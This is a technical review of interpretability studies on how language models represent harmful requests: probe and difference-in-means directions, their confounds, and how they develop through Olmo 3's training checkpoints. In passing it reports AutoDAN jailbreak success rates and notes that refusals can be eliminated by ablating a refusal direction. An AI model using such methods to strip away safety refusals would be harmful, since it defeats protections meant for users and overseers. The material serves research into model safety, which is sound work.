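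A method can also miss a signal that is present. In all three versions of Qwen2.5, both of Llorente-Saguer's projection methods had an AUROC below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20. A score based on the angle between an activation and a fitted direction, which ignores the activation's length, stayed above 0.95 in the same layers. A researcher who relied on projections could wrongly conclude that Qwen2.5 hardly distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in these layers.

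### Gemma 3 and the effect of alignment training

Training can also change the harm direction while leaving the two classes easy to separate. Llorente-Saguer applied directions from base models to their instruction-tuned versions. In Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.2, alignment training rotated the direction by 17 to 39 degrees, but the base model's direction had an AUROC at most 0.010 lower than that of a newly fitted one.

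In Gemma 3 the rotation was 73 degrees. This matches the angle between the two pooling methods only by coincidence, since both directions here used max pooling. The base model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.922 on the instruction-tuned model, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it detected only 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for a newly fitted direction. Monitoring the instruction-tuned model with the base model's direction would therefore miss most harmful requests at that false-alarm rate, although the model still separated them well.

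The cause of the rotation is unknown. Llorente-Saguer tested only the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so the rotation may not occur in larger Gemma 3 models. In the Qwen3.5 family, he tested models with up to 9 billion parameters, and the direction rotated by only 16 to 18 degrees at every size. The Gemma result suggests that a direction found in one version of a model may be a poor guide to the direction in another, so researchers should compare harm categories within the same version.

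### The last token of a request

A more basic problem with the difference in means at the last request token is that requests end in different tokens. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a control experiment in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They studied 75 pretraining runs of a 1-billion-parameter model, covering 25 training-data mixtures with three random seeds each, and gave every model the same kind of safety training. Following Zhao and colleagues, they computed a harm direction at the last instruction token from 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, then measured how much of the variation in prompts' scores along this direction depended on which token came last.

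At layer 13 of 16, the last token of a prompt explained 97% to 99% of the variance in "harmfulness" scores in 71 of the 75 runs. In the other four runs, which came from four different data mixtures, it explained only 3% to 5%. Chang and colleagues do not know what the direction measures in those four runs.

The likely cause is the prompts used to compute the direction. In those prompts, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, but only 19% of the harmless ones did, so the subtraction picked up the difference between a word and a punctuation mark.

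Llorente-Saguer had noticed a similar problem and removed final punctuation from all his prompts. Without this step, a classifier using only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. He reports the opposite pattern, with full stops after the harmful AdvBench prompts and hardly any after the harmless Alpaca ones. Both studies drew on AdvBench and Alpaca, so the difference may come from the versions they used or how they prepared the text.

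Chang and colleagues tested only small models with one architecture and closely related training, so their result may not hold for the larger Llama and Qwen models that Zhao and colleagues tested. Sentence endings also don't easily explain the reply-inversion result, since it isn't obvious why making a request look as if it ended in a word would lead a model to say that baking a cake could cause harm.

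The direction also measured something other than the final token. Chang and colleagues subtracted the average score for each final token, which left only differences between prompts with the same ending. In 21 of the 25 data mixtures, the remaining scores still correlated at 0.74 on average between models from different pretraining runs. The experiment did not establish whether this shared signal was harmfulness.

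Chang and colleagues did not compare harm categories, so the effect on them is an inference. Malware requests may often end in words such as "computer" or "network", and hateful requests in the name of a group. Directions computed at the last request token would then differ between the two categories even if the model represented their harmfulness identically. Conversely, if every harmful prompt ended in a question mark and every harmless one in a full stop, all the category directions would include that punctuation difference and look more alike than they should.

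Differences in how instructions end could also help explain why Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do. They read refusal at a template token that is the same for every request. In most of the models that Chang and colleagues studied, the instruction's final token explained 19% to 57% of the variance in refusal scores at layer 13, far less than for harm scores.

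To compare categories fairly, researchers would therefore need to give all prompts the same final token, or subtract the average for each final token as Chang and colleagues did. Matched pairs remove the final token's effect only if both prompts in a pair end with the same token. Max pooling depends less on the final token, but it draws on the whole request, including words that reveal the topic.

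## Fifty-five harm types and one dominant direction

If a model has a single representation of harmfulness, researchers should find nearly the same direction whichever type of harm they start from. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate probe for each of the 55 harm subcategories in CatQA and found that their directions were nearly parallel. However, the paper contrasted every type of harm with the same class of everyday instructions, which can make directions look alike even when the model represents the harms differently.

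### The 55 probes

For each subcategory, Shah and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish 10 harmful questions from 10 Alpaca instructions. The probe for harm type k computes:

f_k(x) = sigmoid(w_k · x + b_k)

Here x is an activation, b_k is a constant, and the sigmoid function turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The team used the weight vector w_k as the direction for that type of harm. The probes used all of a prompt's tokens. Their activations came from the attention output, before it is added to the residual stream, because probes there did better on nearly every measure.

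On held-out data, the probes had an average accuracy of 0.90 and an average AUROC of 0.97, with little difference between subcategories. But each probe had only 20 prompts, and the team kept a tenth of the data for testing, so splitting by prompt would leave only two test prompts per probe. Splitting by token could put words from the same question in both the training and test sets, which would make the test too easy.

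The probes did much worse on new datasets. A detector that used the highest of the 55 probe scores had an average accuracy of 0.65 on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. Calling everything safe would give 0.5. The detector rarely flagged the maths problems but missed many harmful requests, especially in the earliest and latest layers. It missed considerably more in Qwen2 7B.

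### Singular values and effective rank

To see how much the 55 directions had in common, Shah and colleagues stacked the weight vectors as rows of a matrix and applied singular value decomposition. This method finds the direction along which the rows have the greatest total squared length, then repeats the search among directions perpendicular to those already found. The squares of the singular values s₁, s₂ and so on are the total squared lengths along these directions, in order.

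The effective rank K is the smallest number of directions that together hold a chosen share τ of the total:

K = min { m : (s₁² + … + s_m²) / (s₁² + … + s₅₅²) ≥ τ }

For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a total squared length of 202. The first dimension holds 200 of this, or 99%, so the effective rank at τ = 0.95 is 1.

In Llama, the 55 probe directions had an effective rank of 1 at τ = 0.95 in every layer except the second-to-last, meaning that one component held at least 95% of the squared weight. If the 55 vectors were equally long and all at the same angle to each other, any two would have a cosine of at least about 0.95, or an angle of at most about 18 degrees. This may be why taking the highest of the 55 scores helped so little on HarmBench, since nearly parallel probes tend to miss the same requests.

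Effective rank measures how large the components are, not what they do. In the two-vector example, the second dimension holds only 1% of the squared length but everything that distinguishes the vectors. So although Shah and colleagues call the harmfulness subspace "strikingly low-rank", a small component specific to malware could still affect how the model treats malware.

### New probes after the first directions are removed

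The team also tested whether each type of harm had only one direction. They removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. In Llama, the new probes averaged 0.87 accuracy and 0.96 AUROC, almost as high as the original ones. They would have performed at chance if the removed directions had held all the information.

This is good evidence that no single probe direction contains all the information that separates ransomware questions, for example, from Alpaca instructions, but it does not show that the model has two concepts of ransomware. *LEACE* (2023) proves that, under any convex loss, linear classifiers can do no better than a constant prediction if and only if the two classes have equal means. Removing a probe's direction does not usually make the means equal, because the probe's weights need not point along the difference between them.

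For example, suppose ransomware questions have a mean activation of (4, 3) and Alpaca instructions a mean of (0, 0). A probe might use only the first dimension because the second is noisier. Removing the first dimension leaves means of (0, 3) and (0, 0), so a new probe can still separate the classes.

This helps explain why a newly fitted direction did poorly in Llorente-Saguer's removal test, while the new probes did well. He removed the difference in means, which makes the two means equal, whereas Shah and colleagues removed a probe direction. The contrast may therefore reflect what each removed rather than a disagreement about how many harm signals a model has. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even equal means do not force AUROC down to 0.5, because AUROC measures ranking.

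Shah and colleagues completed one round of the procedure. Counting the dimensions that separate CatQA questions from Alpaca instructions would require more rounds, and some of those dimensions might be unrelated to harm. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, ran repeated rounds for personas, such as a habit of using emoji. They trained a probe, removed its direction and retrained, stopping when accuracy was about to fall to chance.

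The new probes also resembled each other, though less closely. Their effective rank was above 1 in every layer at τ = 0.95, but 1 in every layer at τ = 0.84. The 55 harm types therefore share a second direction, roughly orthogonal to the dominant one, that also separates them from Alpaca.

### Steering and ablation

Shah and colleagues next intervened along the dominant direction v, the first component of the decomposition. They steered with a formula that keeps the length of the activation constant:

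x′ = ‖x‖ (x − αv) / ‖x − αv‖

They intervened at the five layers where the combined detector had done best on new datasets. The safety test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and the classifier Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. They also used 200 requests from AdvBench to test steering against AutoDAN, an automated attack that improves a jailbreak prompt over many rounds.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B |
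|---|---|---|
| Safe answers without intervention | 89% | 92% |
| Safe answers, all 55 directions ablated | 91% | 94% |
| Safe answers, dominant direction ablated | 91% | 92% |
| AutoDAN success without steering | 94% | 100% |
| AutoDAN success with steering | 50% | 100% |

Ablating these directions produced only two more safe answers in 100, which is well within chance variation. More importantly, if recognising harm and refusing depended on them, ablation should have made Llama answer more harmful requests, as ablating Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction did.

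Shah and colleagues suggest that harmfulness has further dimensions that the ablation did not remove, which is consistent with the success of the new probes. Alternatively, the other 27 layers may have supplied the missing information, or the directions may not represent anything that Llama uses to decide whether to refuse.

Steering had a much larger effect in Llama. It almost halved AutoDAN's success rate, and stronger steering eliminated unsafe answers on JailbreakBench with a small loss of accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Pushing activations along the dominant direction can therefore change behaviour. This is weaker evidence that the direction represents harmfulness, because Llama Guard checks for harmful content and may classify an incoherent answer as safe. Steering along random directions at the same strength would help to show whether the effect is specific to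 this direction or comes from disrupting the model generally.

It is also unclear whether subtracting v added harmfulness to the model's representations or removed it. Singular value decomposition doesn't determine the sign of v, so v could point towards the harmful questions or towards the Alpaca instructions. If subtracting v added harmfulness, the result would agree with Zhao and colleagues, who found that adding their harmfulness direction made models refuse. If it removed harmfulness, the increase in safety would need another explanation, such as a reduced ability to write harmful answers.

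The benefit also depended on the model and on where the team steered. Steering along the dominant direction from residual-stream probes gave no consistent improvement in Llama. In Qwen, steering made JailbreakBench answers much safer but left AutoDAN's success rate at 100%. Shah and colleagues suggest that Llama may have a stronger concept of harmfulness. It seems at least as likely that the direction was poorly estimated, since the Qwen probes transferred badly to HarmBench, while Llorente-Saguer separated harmful and harmless requests very well in the related Qwen2.5.

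### How a shared safe class makes directions agree

The effective rank is low because the probe directions are similar, but this similarity could come from the safe prompts. It is easiest to see with differences in means. Let m_k be the average activation for harm type k, m₀ the average for the safe prompts, and m̄ the average over all harm types. Each category direction then has two parts:

m_k − m₀ = (m̄ − m₀) + (m_k − m̄)

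The first part is the same for every type of harm. It includes every average difference between CatQA and Alpaca, such as topic, sentence form and length, as well as any difference in harmfulness. If this shared part is much longer than the second, all 55 directions will be nearly parallel.

Suppose two harm categories have means of (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their shared safe class has a mean of (0, 0). Suppose a researcher instead matches each category with safe prompts of the same topic and form, whose means are (9, 0.5) and (9, −0.5).

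| Safe prompts | First direction | Second direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both categories | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.98 |
| Matched to each category | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 |

Both rows use the same harmful prompts. With the shared safe class, one component accounts for 99% of the squared length, so the effective rank at τ = 0.95 is 1. With matched safe prompts, the first component accounts for only 80%, and the effective rank is 2. Most of the apparent agreement came from the first dimension, where the matched safe prompts have values almost as high as the harmful ones.

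Matching does not always reduce agreement. If the matched safe means were (9, 1) and (9, −1), both directions would be (1, 0), their cosine would be 1, and the second dimension would contain only topic. The low effective rank that Shah and colleagues found could therefore reflect one concept of harm or several. Park and colleagues built matched pairs for the CatQA categories, which allow a fairer comparison.

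Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, measured how a shared baseline affects the vectors for mathematical concepts. Subtracting a single baseline from every concept gave a mean cosine between concept vectors of 0.68 to 0.84 across four models, and even unrelated concepts had nearly parallel vectors. Subtracting the average over all concepts instead reduced the mean cosine to about zero.

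Subtracting the concepts' average removes whatever they share, so that zero is not evidence that they are unrelated. But the subtraction also exposed real structure, since the AUC for distinguishing a concept's direct parent from unrelated concepts rose from 0.67 to 0.90 in a model based on Llama 8B. For harm categories, subtracting the average would remove the differences from Alpaca, along with any genuine harm signal they all share.

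Using few safe prompts also makes the directions more alike. *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations* (Diedrichsen, Ridgway and colleagues, 2011) describes the same effect in brain imaging. When researchers subtract the same noisy control average from every pattern, they subtract the same random error each time, so the patterns become positively correlated. Two directions consisting only of noise would have an expected cosine of about 0.5 if the harmful and safe averages were equally noisy. This effect alone could not explain the Llama result, because one component would then hold only about half of the squared weight.

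These calculations use differences in means, whereas Shah and colleagues used probe weights. The two are related because a logistic probe trained from zero weights on equal-sized classes takes its first training step along the difference in means. The probes also all used Alpaca as their safe class, so any feature that separated Alpaca from all the CatQA questions was useful to every probe. Finding out how much of the 95% comes from this would require retraining the probes on matched prompts.

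The team also clustered the probe directions and compared the clusters with CatQA's 11 categories. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. The low agreement could come from noise, since there were only 10 questions per type, or from CatQA's categories, which place weapons under two headings. The shared safe class does not easily explain it, because a component common to all the vectors cancels out of the distances between them.

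### What the tax planning probe may detect

CatQA includes tax planning as a type of harm. Tax planning is normally lawful, but the questions in this category suggest more wrongdoing than its name does. The example that Bhardwaj and colleagues print is about using tax software to exploit loopholes or avoid reporting requirements. A probe could therefore detect an intention to evade tax, but it could also detect financial vocabulary or just the way CatQA questions begin.

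All 55 examples in the CatQA paper, one per subcategory, start with "How can I", while Alpaca instructions take many forms. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote the CatQA questions with help from a single unaligned language model, so the questions may also share other habits of phrasing. Probes that detected this phrasing would be about equally accurate on ransomware and tax planning, and their directions would be nearly parallel, as Shah and colleagues found.

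An experiment on the same Llama model shows how much sentence form can matter. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish harmful AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Accuracy fell from 99.5% on the original test to 20.6% on the harmless rewrites, which means the classifier flagged nearly four-fifths of them as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to 96.0%.

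Wang and colleagues read the last token's activations in the last layer, so their figures may not apply directly to probes that read every token. The figures don't show that Llama lacks a representation of harm, because a classifier will use sentence form if that is enough to separate its training sets, even when the activations also contain information about harm.

The words that activated Shah and colleagues' probes also give reason to doubt that each probe detects the harm it is labelled with. The team used the probes to score words in 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text. Some high-scoring words fitted their category, such as "terrorism" for weapons. But the weapon probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their top 10 words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". For tax planning at layer 24, the highest-scoring words were "freshly",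 "set" and "warned".

Doda, who also studied the geometry of probe directions, chose not to interpret the directions as universal harmfulness features, and the same caution applies here. A direct test would give the tax planning probe lawful questions with the same opening, such as "How can I file my tax return on time?" If these scored as high as questions about hiding income, the probe would be detecting tax or phrasing rather than harm.

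## Seven harm categories followed through the training of Olmo 3

A model with random weights has learned nothing about harm. If its activations separate harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions, or place some harm categories closer together than others, the cause must be in the prompts. Comparing directions before, during and after training therefore gives some idea of how much they reflect what the model has learned. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, 2026), an exploratory report posted on LessWrong, makes this comparison for seven harm categories in a single model.

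### What the study compared at each checkpoint

Most developers release only a model's finished weights. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI also released the training data and intermediate versions of the model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they pretrained the 7-billion-parameter version on 5.93 trillion tokens, in batches of about 4 million tokens. To produce the base model, they then midtrained it on 100 billion tokens with more maths, code and instruction data, and trained it on long documents. They next used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning to produce the final Instruct model.

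Pace and colleagues analysed 39 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Twenty-eight came from pretraining, seven came from midtraining and long-document training, and the other four were the base, SFT, DPO and Instruct models. The pretraining checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at first and 100,000 steps apart later. The last one is from step 900,000, only about 60% of the way through pretraining.

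The harmful prompts came from the seven most common categories in BeaverTails: violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime, discrimination, hate speech, and privacy violation. None of these is specifically about cyber offences, sexual content or self-harm. For each category, the team computed a direction as the difference in means between 1,000 harmful prompts and harmless prompts from Alpaca, and kept up to 150 more for testing. They also computed a general harm direction using equal numbers of prompts from all seven categories. They used the same prompts at every checkpoint, so any change in a direction came from the model.

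They read every direction at layer 15, where the general harm direction had its highest AUROC in the Instruct model. Another layer might have worked better earlier in training. They do not say which token position they used, which matters because Chang and colleagues found that a harm direction can mostly reflect a prompt's final token.

At each checkpoint, the team measured the cosine between each category direction and the general harm direction. They also split each category direction d into a part along general harm and a remainder, where ĝ is the general harm direction scaled to length 1:

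p = d · ĝ

r = ‖d − p ĝ‖

If the categories differed only in how harmful they were, r would be zero for all of them. If p is 8 and r is 6, the category direction has length 10 and its cosine with general harm is 0.8. At six checkpoints, the team also compared the seven category directions with one another.

### Privacy lies furthest from the other categories

The seven directions overlapped but remained distinct. Violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime and non-violent crime formed a fairly tight cluster. Discrimination and hate speech were usually further out, and privacy was the clearest outlier. Comparing each category with general harm gave a similar order, with violence and non-violent crime among the closest and privacy the furthest away.

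This may be compatible with the nearly parallel probe directions that Shah and colleagues found, because directions can all be close together while some are consistently closer than others. As in that study, the shared Alpaca prompts make all seven directions more alike, but they do not explain why the privacy direction is less similar to the rest.

A category's distance from the general harm direction depends partly on which categories the team chose. The general direction is essentially the average of the seven category directions, and four of those are about violence, drugs or crime. Suppose every category direction has a harm component of 1 and a topic component of 1, and that the four crime-related categories share one topic dimension while the other three each have their own. The four would then have a cosine of 0.94 with the average and the other three 0.69, even though the harm component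 is equally strong in all seven. If the team had chosen three kinds of privacy violation and one kind of crime, crime might have been the outlier. Comparisons between pairs of categories avoid this problem, though they also mix harm with topic.

The labels may also bring some categories closer together. In *BeaverTails* (2023), annotators labelled question-answer pairs, and one pair can have several labels. The same prompt can therefore count towards both violence and non-violent crime, which would make the averages for those two categories more similar. A fairly innocent question can also receive a harm label because of its answer.

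### Most of the arrangement is in place early

The cosines between the categories and general harm changed sharply between the untrained model and about step 1,000, then stayed fairly flat for the rest of pretraining. By step 1,000 the model had processed about 4 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of its pretraining data, and the learning rate was still rising and would peak at step 2,000. A model at this stage has probably learned which words tend to occur together, but little about what makes a request harmful.

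The cosines between pairs of categories changed most between the untrained model and step 100,000, and changed little after that. Pace and colleagues call step 100,000 mid-pretraining, but it is only about 7% of the way through pretraining by number of tokens.

The directions themselves kept changing. The general harm direction stayed similar within three blocks of checkpoints: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining together with the base model, and the stages from SFT onwards. The largest single change came between the base model and SFT. All seven categories showed nearly the same pattern.

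Directions can change a lot while the angles between them stay the same. Suppose two categories have directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8. If training rotates the space by 90 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Each direction is now perpendicular to its original, but the cosine between the two is still 0.8. A similar change may have happened in Olmo 3, although the team did not settle whether one transformation could explain most of the changes.

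The arrangement was mostly stable but changed most during SFT, when privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to general harm, though the categories still did not converge. The two may have moved closer because safety training teaches the model to respond to all the categories similarly, by refusing.

However, this step covers more than one round of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that the SFT version of Olmo 3 Instruct starts from a model that Ai2 had already fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. Pace and colleagues did not know how many training steps separated their base and SFT checkpoints. The model card for a rerun of the recipe, *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints*, lists 42,856 steps for the reasoning stage and 3,252 for the stage after it. The shift in privacy and hate speech could have happened in either stage.

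The later stages also give some evidence that a model's representation of harmfulness can change separately from its tendency to refuse. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* reports that the model's safety-related values strengthened during SFT and weakened during DPO, mostly because the model refused less. Yet the harm directions that Pace and colleagues measured after SFT largely persisted through DPO. The two studies used different measurements, so this evidence is only suggestive.

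### Harm detection in an untrained model

On BeaverTails and Alpaca test prompts, the category directions had an AUROC of about 0.9 even near the start of training. The model could not have learned to recognise harm by then, so the directions probably detected differences in vocabulary.

An untrained model can do this because it gives each token its own random vector. As a rough approximation, the average activation for a set of prompts is the sum of these vectors, weighted by how often each token occurs. The difference in means is then:

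v ≈ Σ (f₁(w) − f₀(w)) e(w)

Here f₁(w) and f₀(w) are the frequencies of token w in the harmful and harmless prompts, and e(w) is the random vector for w. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so v works like a word-counting classifier that gives high scores to prompts containing tokens more common in the harmful set. Two categories with similar vocabulary will therefore have similar directions before any training.

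Wang and colleagues had already found that counting words is enough to distinguish many of these harmful datasets from harmless ones. Their naive Bayes classifiers, which used only the frequencies of words and short word sequences, were 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. Classifiers trained on activations scored above 98%.

They also compared layers in trained models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier using the first layer was 97.9% accurate on test prompts from its training datasets, BeaverTails and Alpaca, but 23.3% accurate on harmful prompts from AdvBench. The middle layer did only a little better on AdvBench, at 31.7%. The AdvBench test contained only harmful prompts, so some of this drop may come from a badly placed threshold rather than a direction that doesn't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. AUROC can help distinguish the two explanations.

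When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each dataset, far better than the classifiers did on new datasets. But these prompts came from the original datasets, where the wording also reveals whether a prompt is safe. Asking the models about the harmless rewrites that misled the classifiers would have been a fairer comparison.

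Pace and colleagues ran the same analysis for a truthfulness direction, using a dataset about cities. Its AUROC rose during pretraining instead of starting near 1, so a difference in means does not automatically score well in an untrained model. They suspect that the cities dataset has fewer of the shortcuts that distinguish BeaverTails from Alpaca.

### Controls for vocabulary and sentence form

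The team then tested the same directions, computed from BeaverTails and Alpaca, on different prompts. For one control, a language model rewrote both the harmful and harmless test prompts with different vocabulary. The other controls used datasets from Wang and colleagues, including their "cleaned" prompts, which are harmless but keep the sentence form of the harmful originals.

| Test prompts | Differences that remain besides harm | AUROC during training |
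|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails and Alpaca | vocabulary, sentence form, source | near the ceiling from the start |
| The same prompts, rewritten | sentence form, some common words | about 0.6 to 0.8 early on in some categories, but near the ceiling for violence and privacy; high after SFT |
| MaliciousInstruct and several harmless sets | vocabulary, sentence form, source | high at some early checkpoints, with irregular changes |
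| AdvBench or HarmBench and cleaned versions | the replaced words | near chance in the untrained model, then a fairly steady rise |
| AdvBench or HarmBench and rephrased cleaned versions | the replaced words, sentence form | high again early on, with irregular changes |

The rewriting removed only some of the vocabulary cues. The instructions banned the original nouns and verbs but not pronouns or question words. They also required rare synonyms, technical terms or obscure slang in the harmful prompts, which may have introduced a new difference. Whatever cue remained was strong enough for violence and privacy to score near the ceiling in an untrained model.

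The cleaned prompts provide the best evidence that training creates a harm signal. In an untrained model, the directions barely separated these prompts from the harmful originals, but they did so increasingly well at later checkpoints. When GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned prompts, they again differed from the originals in form, and AUROC at early checkpoints rose. Sentence form therefore affects these directions, as it did Wang and colleagues' classifiers.

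Even the cleaned prompts differ from the originals in individual words, such as "bread" in place of "bomb". A trained model could place "bomb" near other alarming words without representing the intention behind the request. This is a real concern because Wang and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are safe. Pace and colleagues did not report testing on XSTest.

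AUROC can also rise during training even if the direction stays the same. The team found that prompts of the same class clustered much more tightly as training progressed. For example, suppose the average harmful and harmless scores along a direction are 1 apart, and the scores in each class follow a bell curve. Reducing the standard deviation of both classes from 2 to 0.5 raises the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.92.

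Because of this clustering, even a direction computed from random labels can score well by chance late in training. The team randomly swapped the "safe" and "unsafe" labels of the training prompts and computed a new direction, 20 times. The average AUROC was 0.51, as expected, but individual runs varied widely at later checkpoints. If one randomly labelled group contains 52% harmful prompts and the other 48%, their difference in means is 4% of the true harm direction plus noise. When the clusters are tight, the noise is small and the direction points almost the right way. If the imbalance is reversed, the direction points the opposite way and the AUROC falls far below 0.5.

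### How much of the category arrangement is learned

Pace and colleagues saw the broad arrangement of the categories even in the untrained model. So the arrangement in the finished model, where violence lies near drugs and weapons and privacy lies further away, is weak evidence that the model has learned a system of harm categories. Similar vocabulary in neighbouring categories could produce much the same arrangement.

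Training changed the cosines considerably in the first 100,000 steps, so vocabulary does not fully explain them. But models also learn early that words such as "gun" and "knife" occur in similar contexts. This would bring violence and weapons closer by topic, whether or not the model represented either as harmful.

The controls tested how well the directions detected harm, not the angles between them, so they do not settle the question. The team also used the same general harm benchmarks for all seven directions. The results on cleaned prompts are evidence of a learned signal for harm in general, but they cannot show whether the privacy direction contains one specific to privacy.

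Privacy is a particular problem because it is both the geometric outlier and one of the two categories that an untrained model could still detect after the rewriting. Privacy prompts might contain more people's names, for example, which could explain both results. But violence had an equally persistent cue and did not become an outlier.

Privacy and hate speech shifted during fine-tuning, which is better evidence of learning because the prompts stayed the same, so their wording alone cannot explain the change. But fine-tuning also changes how a model represents questions and instructions in general, which could affect some categories more than others.

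A more direct test would give each category its own cleaned prompts and recompute the angles at every checkpoint. An arrangement already present in the untrained model would still reflect the prompts, while one that appeared only during training would be stronger evidence that the model had learned it. BeaverTails could not easily replace the cleaned prompts. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* counts 134,185 training examples in the dataset's "safe" category, but these can include harmful questions that received safe answers.

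### Adding harmfulness has more effect than subtracting it

To test whether the directions affected behaviour, the team steered the Instruct model with directions from six checkpoints. They tried strengths from −2 to 2, with positive values pushing towards harmfulness. The test prompts were a balanced mix of harmful ones and harmless ones from Alpaca. A language model classified each answer as a refusal, a relevant reply or incoherent text.

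Without steering, the model refused about 31% of the questions. Steering toward harmfulness raised this to nearly 100% in some cases, while steering away from it lowered the rate only modestly. Pace and colleagues suggest that harmfulness is only one of the inputs to refusal.

The starting point exaggerates the difference, because a refusal rate of 31% can rise by 69 percentage points but fall by only 31. A modest fall is still surprising, because subtracting the Instruct model's own general harm direction at strength 1 moves the average harmful prompt to the position of the average Alpaca prompt at layer 15. If refusal depended only on that position, the model should have stopped refusing most harmful questions.

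Reblitz-Richardson eliminated refusals in Olmo 3 by ablating the refusal direction, so they are not especially hard to remove. The modest fall in refusals when Pace and colleagues steered the model, together with Reblitz-Richardson's interchange experiment, supports the view that refusal has other inputs. However, Pace and colleagues steered at a single layer, and later layers may have recovered information about harm that the subtraction left in place.

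Directions from the earliest checkpoints often made the output incoherent and did not control refusal reliably, even after the team adjusted their length. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards had more predictable effects, and those from SFT or later had much stronger effects. This may mean that fine-tuning makes refusal more sensitive to harmfulness, but part of the difference could come from the change in the directions. For example, if a pretraining direction had a cosine of 0.5 with the Instruct direction, it would push the Instruct model only half as far along its current harm direction as an Instruct direction of the same length.

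The steering results compare checkpoints rather than harm categories, so they don't show whether the part of the privacy direction that differs from general harm affects the model's behaviour.

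## What remains of each category after the shared harm component is removed

Park and colleagues removed the general harm component from each category direction and steered models with what remained, which they call the category residual, to test whether it affects behaviour. If residuals only changed the topic of a request, a single general harm signal could explain how models judge malware, hate and the other harm categories. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

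### Matched pairs and the category residual

Park and colleagues built 100 matched pairs of prompts for each of CatQA's 11 categories, with 20 from each subcategory. They built another set of 100 pairs drawn roughly equally from all the categories. In one pair, both prompts ask for a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, one for illegal cannabis and the other for heirloom tomatoes.

In each of the 11 sample pairs in the paper, both prompts end with the same punctuation mark. If the other pairs do too, the final-token problem that Chang and colleagues found should largely cancel out.

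Harmful and harmless prompts are harder to match by topic in some categories than in others. The malware sample pairs coding a virus that deletes files with coding a backup tool, so both prompts are about computing. The adult content sample pairs a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama. The first prompt is harmful because of its sexual content, so the harmless prompt cannot share that content.

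The team kept a pair only if the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. Harmfulness and refusal therefore always occur together in these pairs, a problem Zhao and colleagues avoided by sorting requests into four groups. Taking the directions from activations at the last token of the request should help, since those activations cluster by harmfulness, but any refusal signal already present there would still affect the directions.

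At every layer, the team computed a direction v for each category and a general harm direction from the pooled set. The category residual is:

r = v − (v · ĝ) ĝ

Here ĝ is the general harm direction scaled to length 1. For example, if a category direction v is (3, 2, 0) and ĝ is (1, 0, 0), then v · ĝ is 3. Subtracting 3ĝ, or (3, 0, 0), from v leaves the residual (0, 2, 0), which is at right angles to ĝ.

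Before the first two experiments, Park and colleagues scaled all the residuals at a given layer to the same length, a fixed fraction of the length of the general harm direction. Residuals of (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0) would therefore become identical. This makes the categories comparable, but it hides how much of each category direction the residual accounts for, and they do not report the original lengths. If a category direction almost coincides with the general harm direction, its residual is short and may consist mostly of sampling error, which the scaling magnifies.

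### Hate and adult content have the strongest residuals

The first experiment used the reply-inversion task, in which the model answers whether a harmless request could cause harm. The team took 100 everyday requests from Alpaca, added a residual to each request's activations at every layer, and measured how much more often the model answered "Certainly".

The residuals for hate and adult content had the largest effects in all three models. Child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller positive effects. The other five categories, which include malware, fraud and economic harm, had weak effects or stayed near the baseline.

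CatQA's categories only partly match the five kinds of harm that people often want to distinguish:

| Kind of harm | Closest CatQA category | Effect of its residual on harm judgements | Does the study isolate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | hate, harassment and violence | one of the two largest | mostly, though the category includes online bullying and terrorism |
| Sexual content | adult content | one of the two largest | mostly, though sexual exploitation of children is under child abuse |
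| Cyber offences | malware and viruses | weak or near baseline | partly, since cybercrime, phishing and data theft are in other categories |
| Self-harm | physical harm | smaller, positive | no, it supplies only 20 of the 100 pairs |
| Weapons | illegal activity; physical harm | smaller, positive in both | no, it supplies 20 of the 100 pairs in each |

The study therefore cannot isolate self-harm or weapons. The 20 pairs in each subcategory might be enough to roughly estimate its residual, but the study analysed only whole categories.

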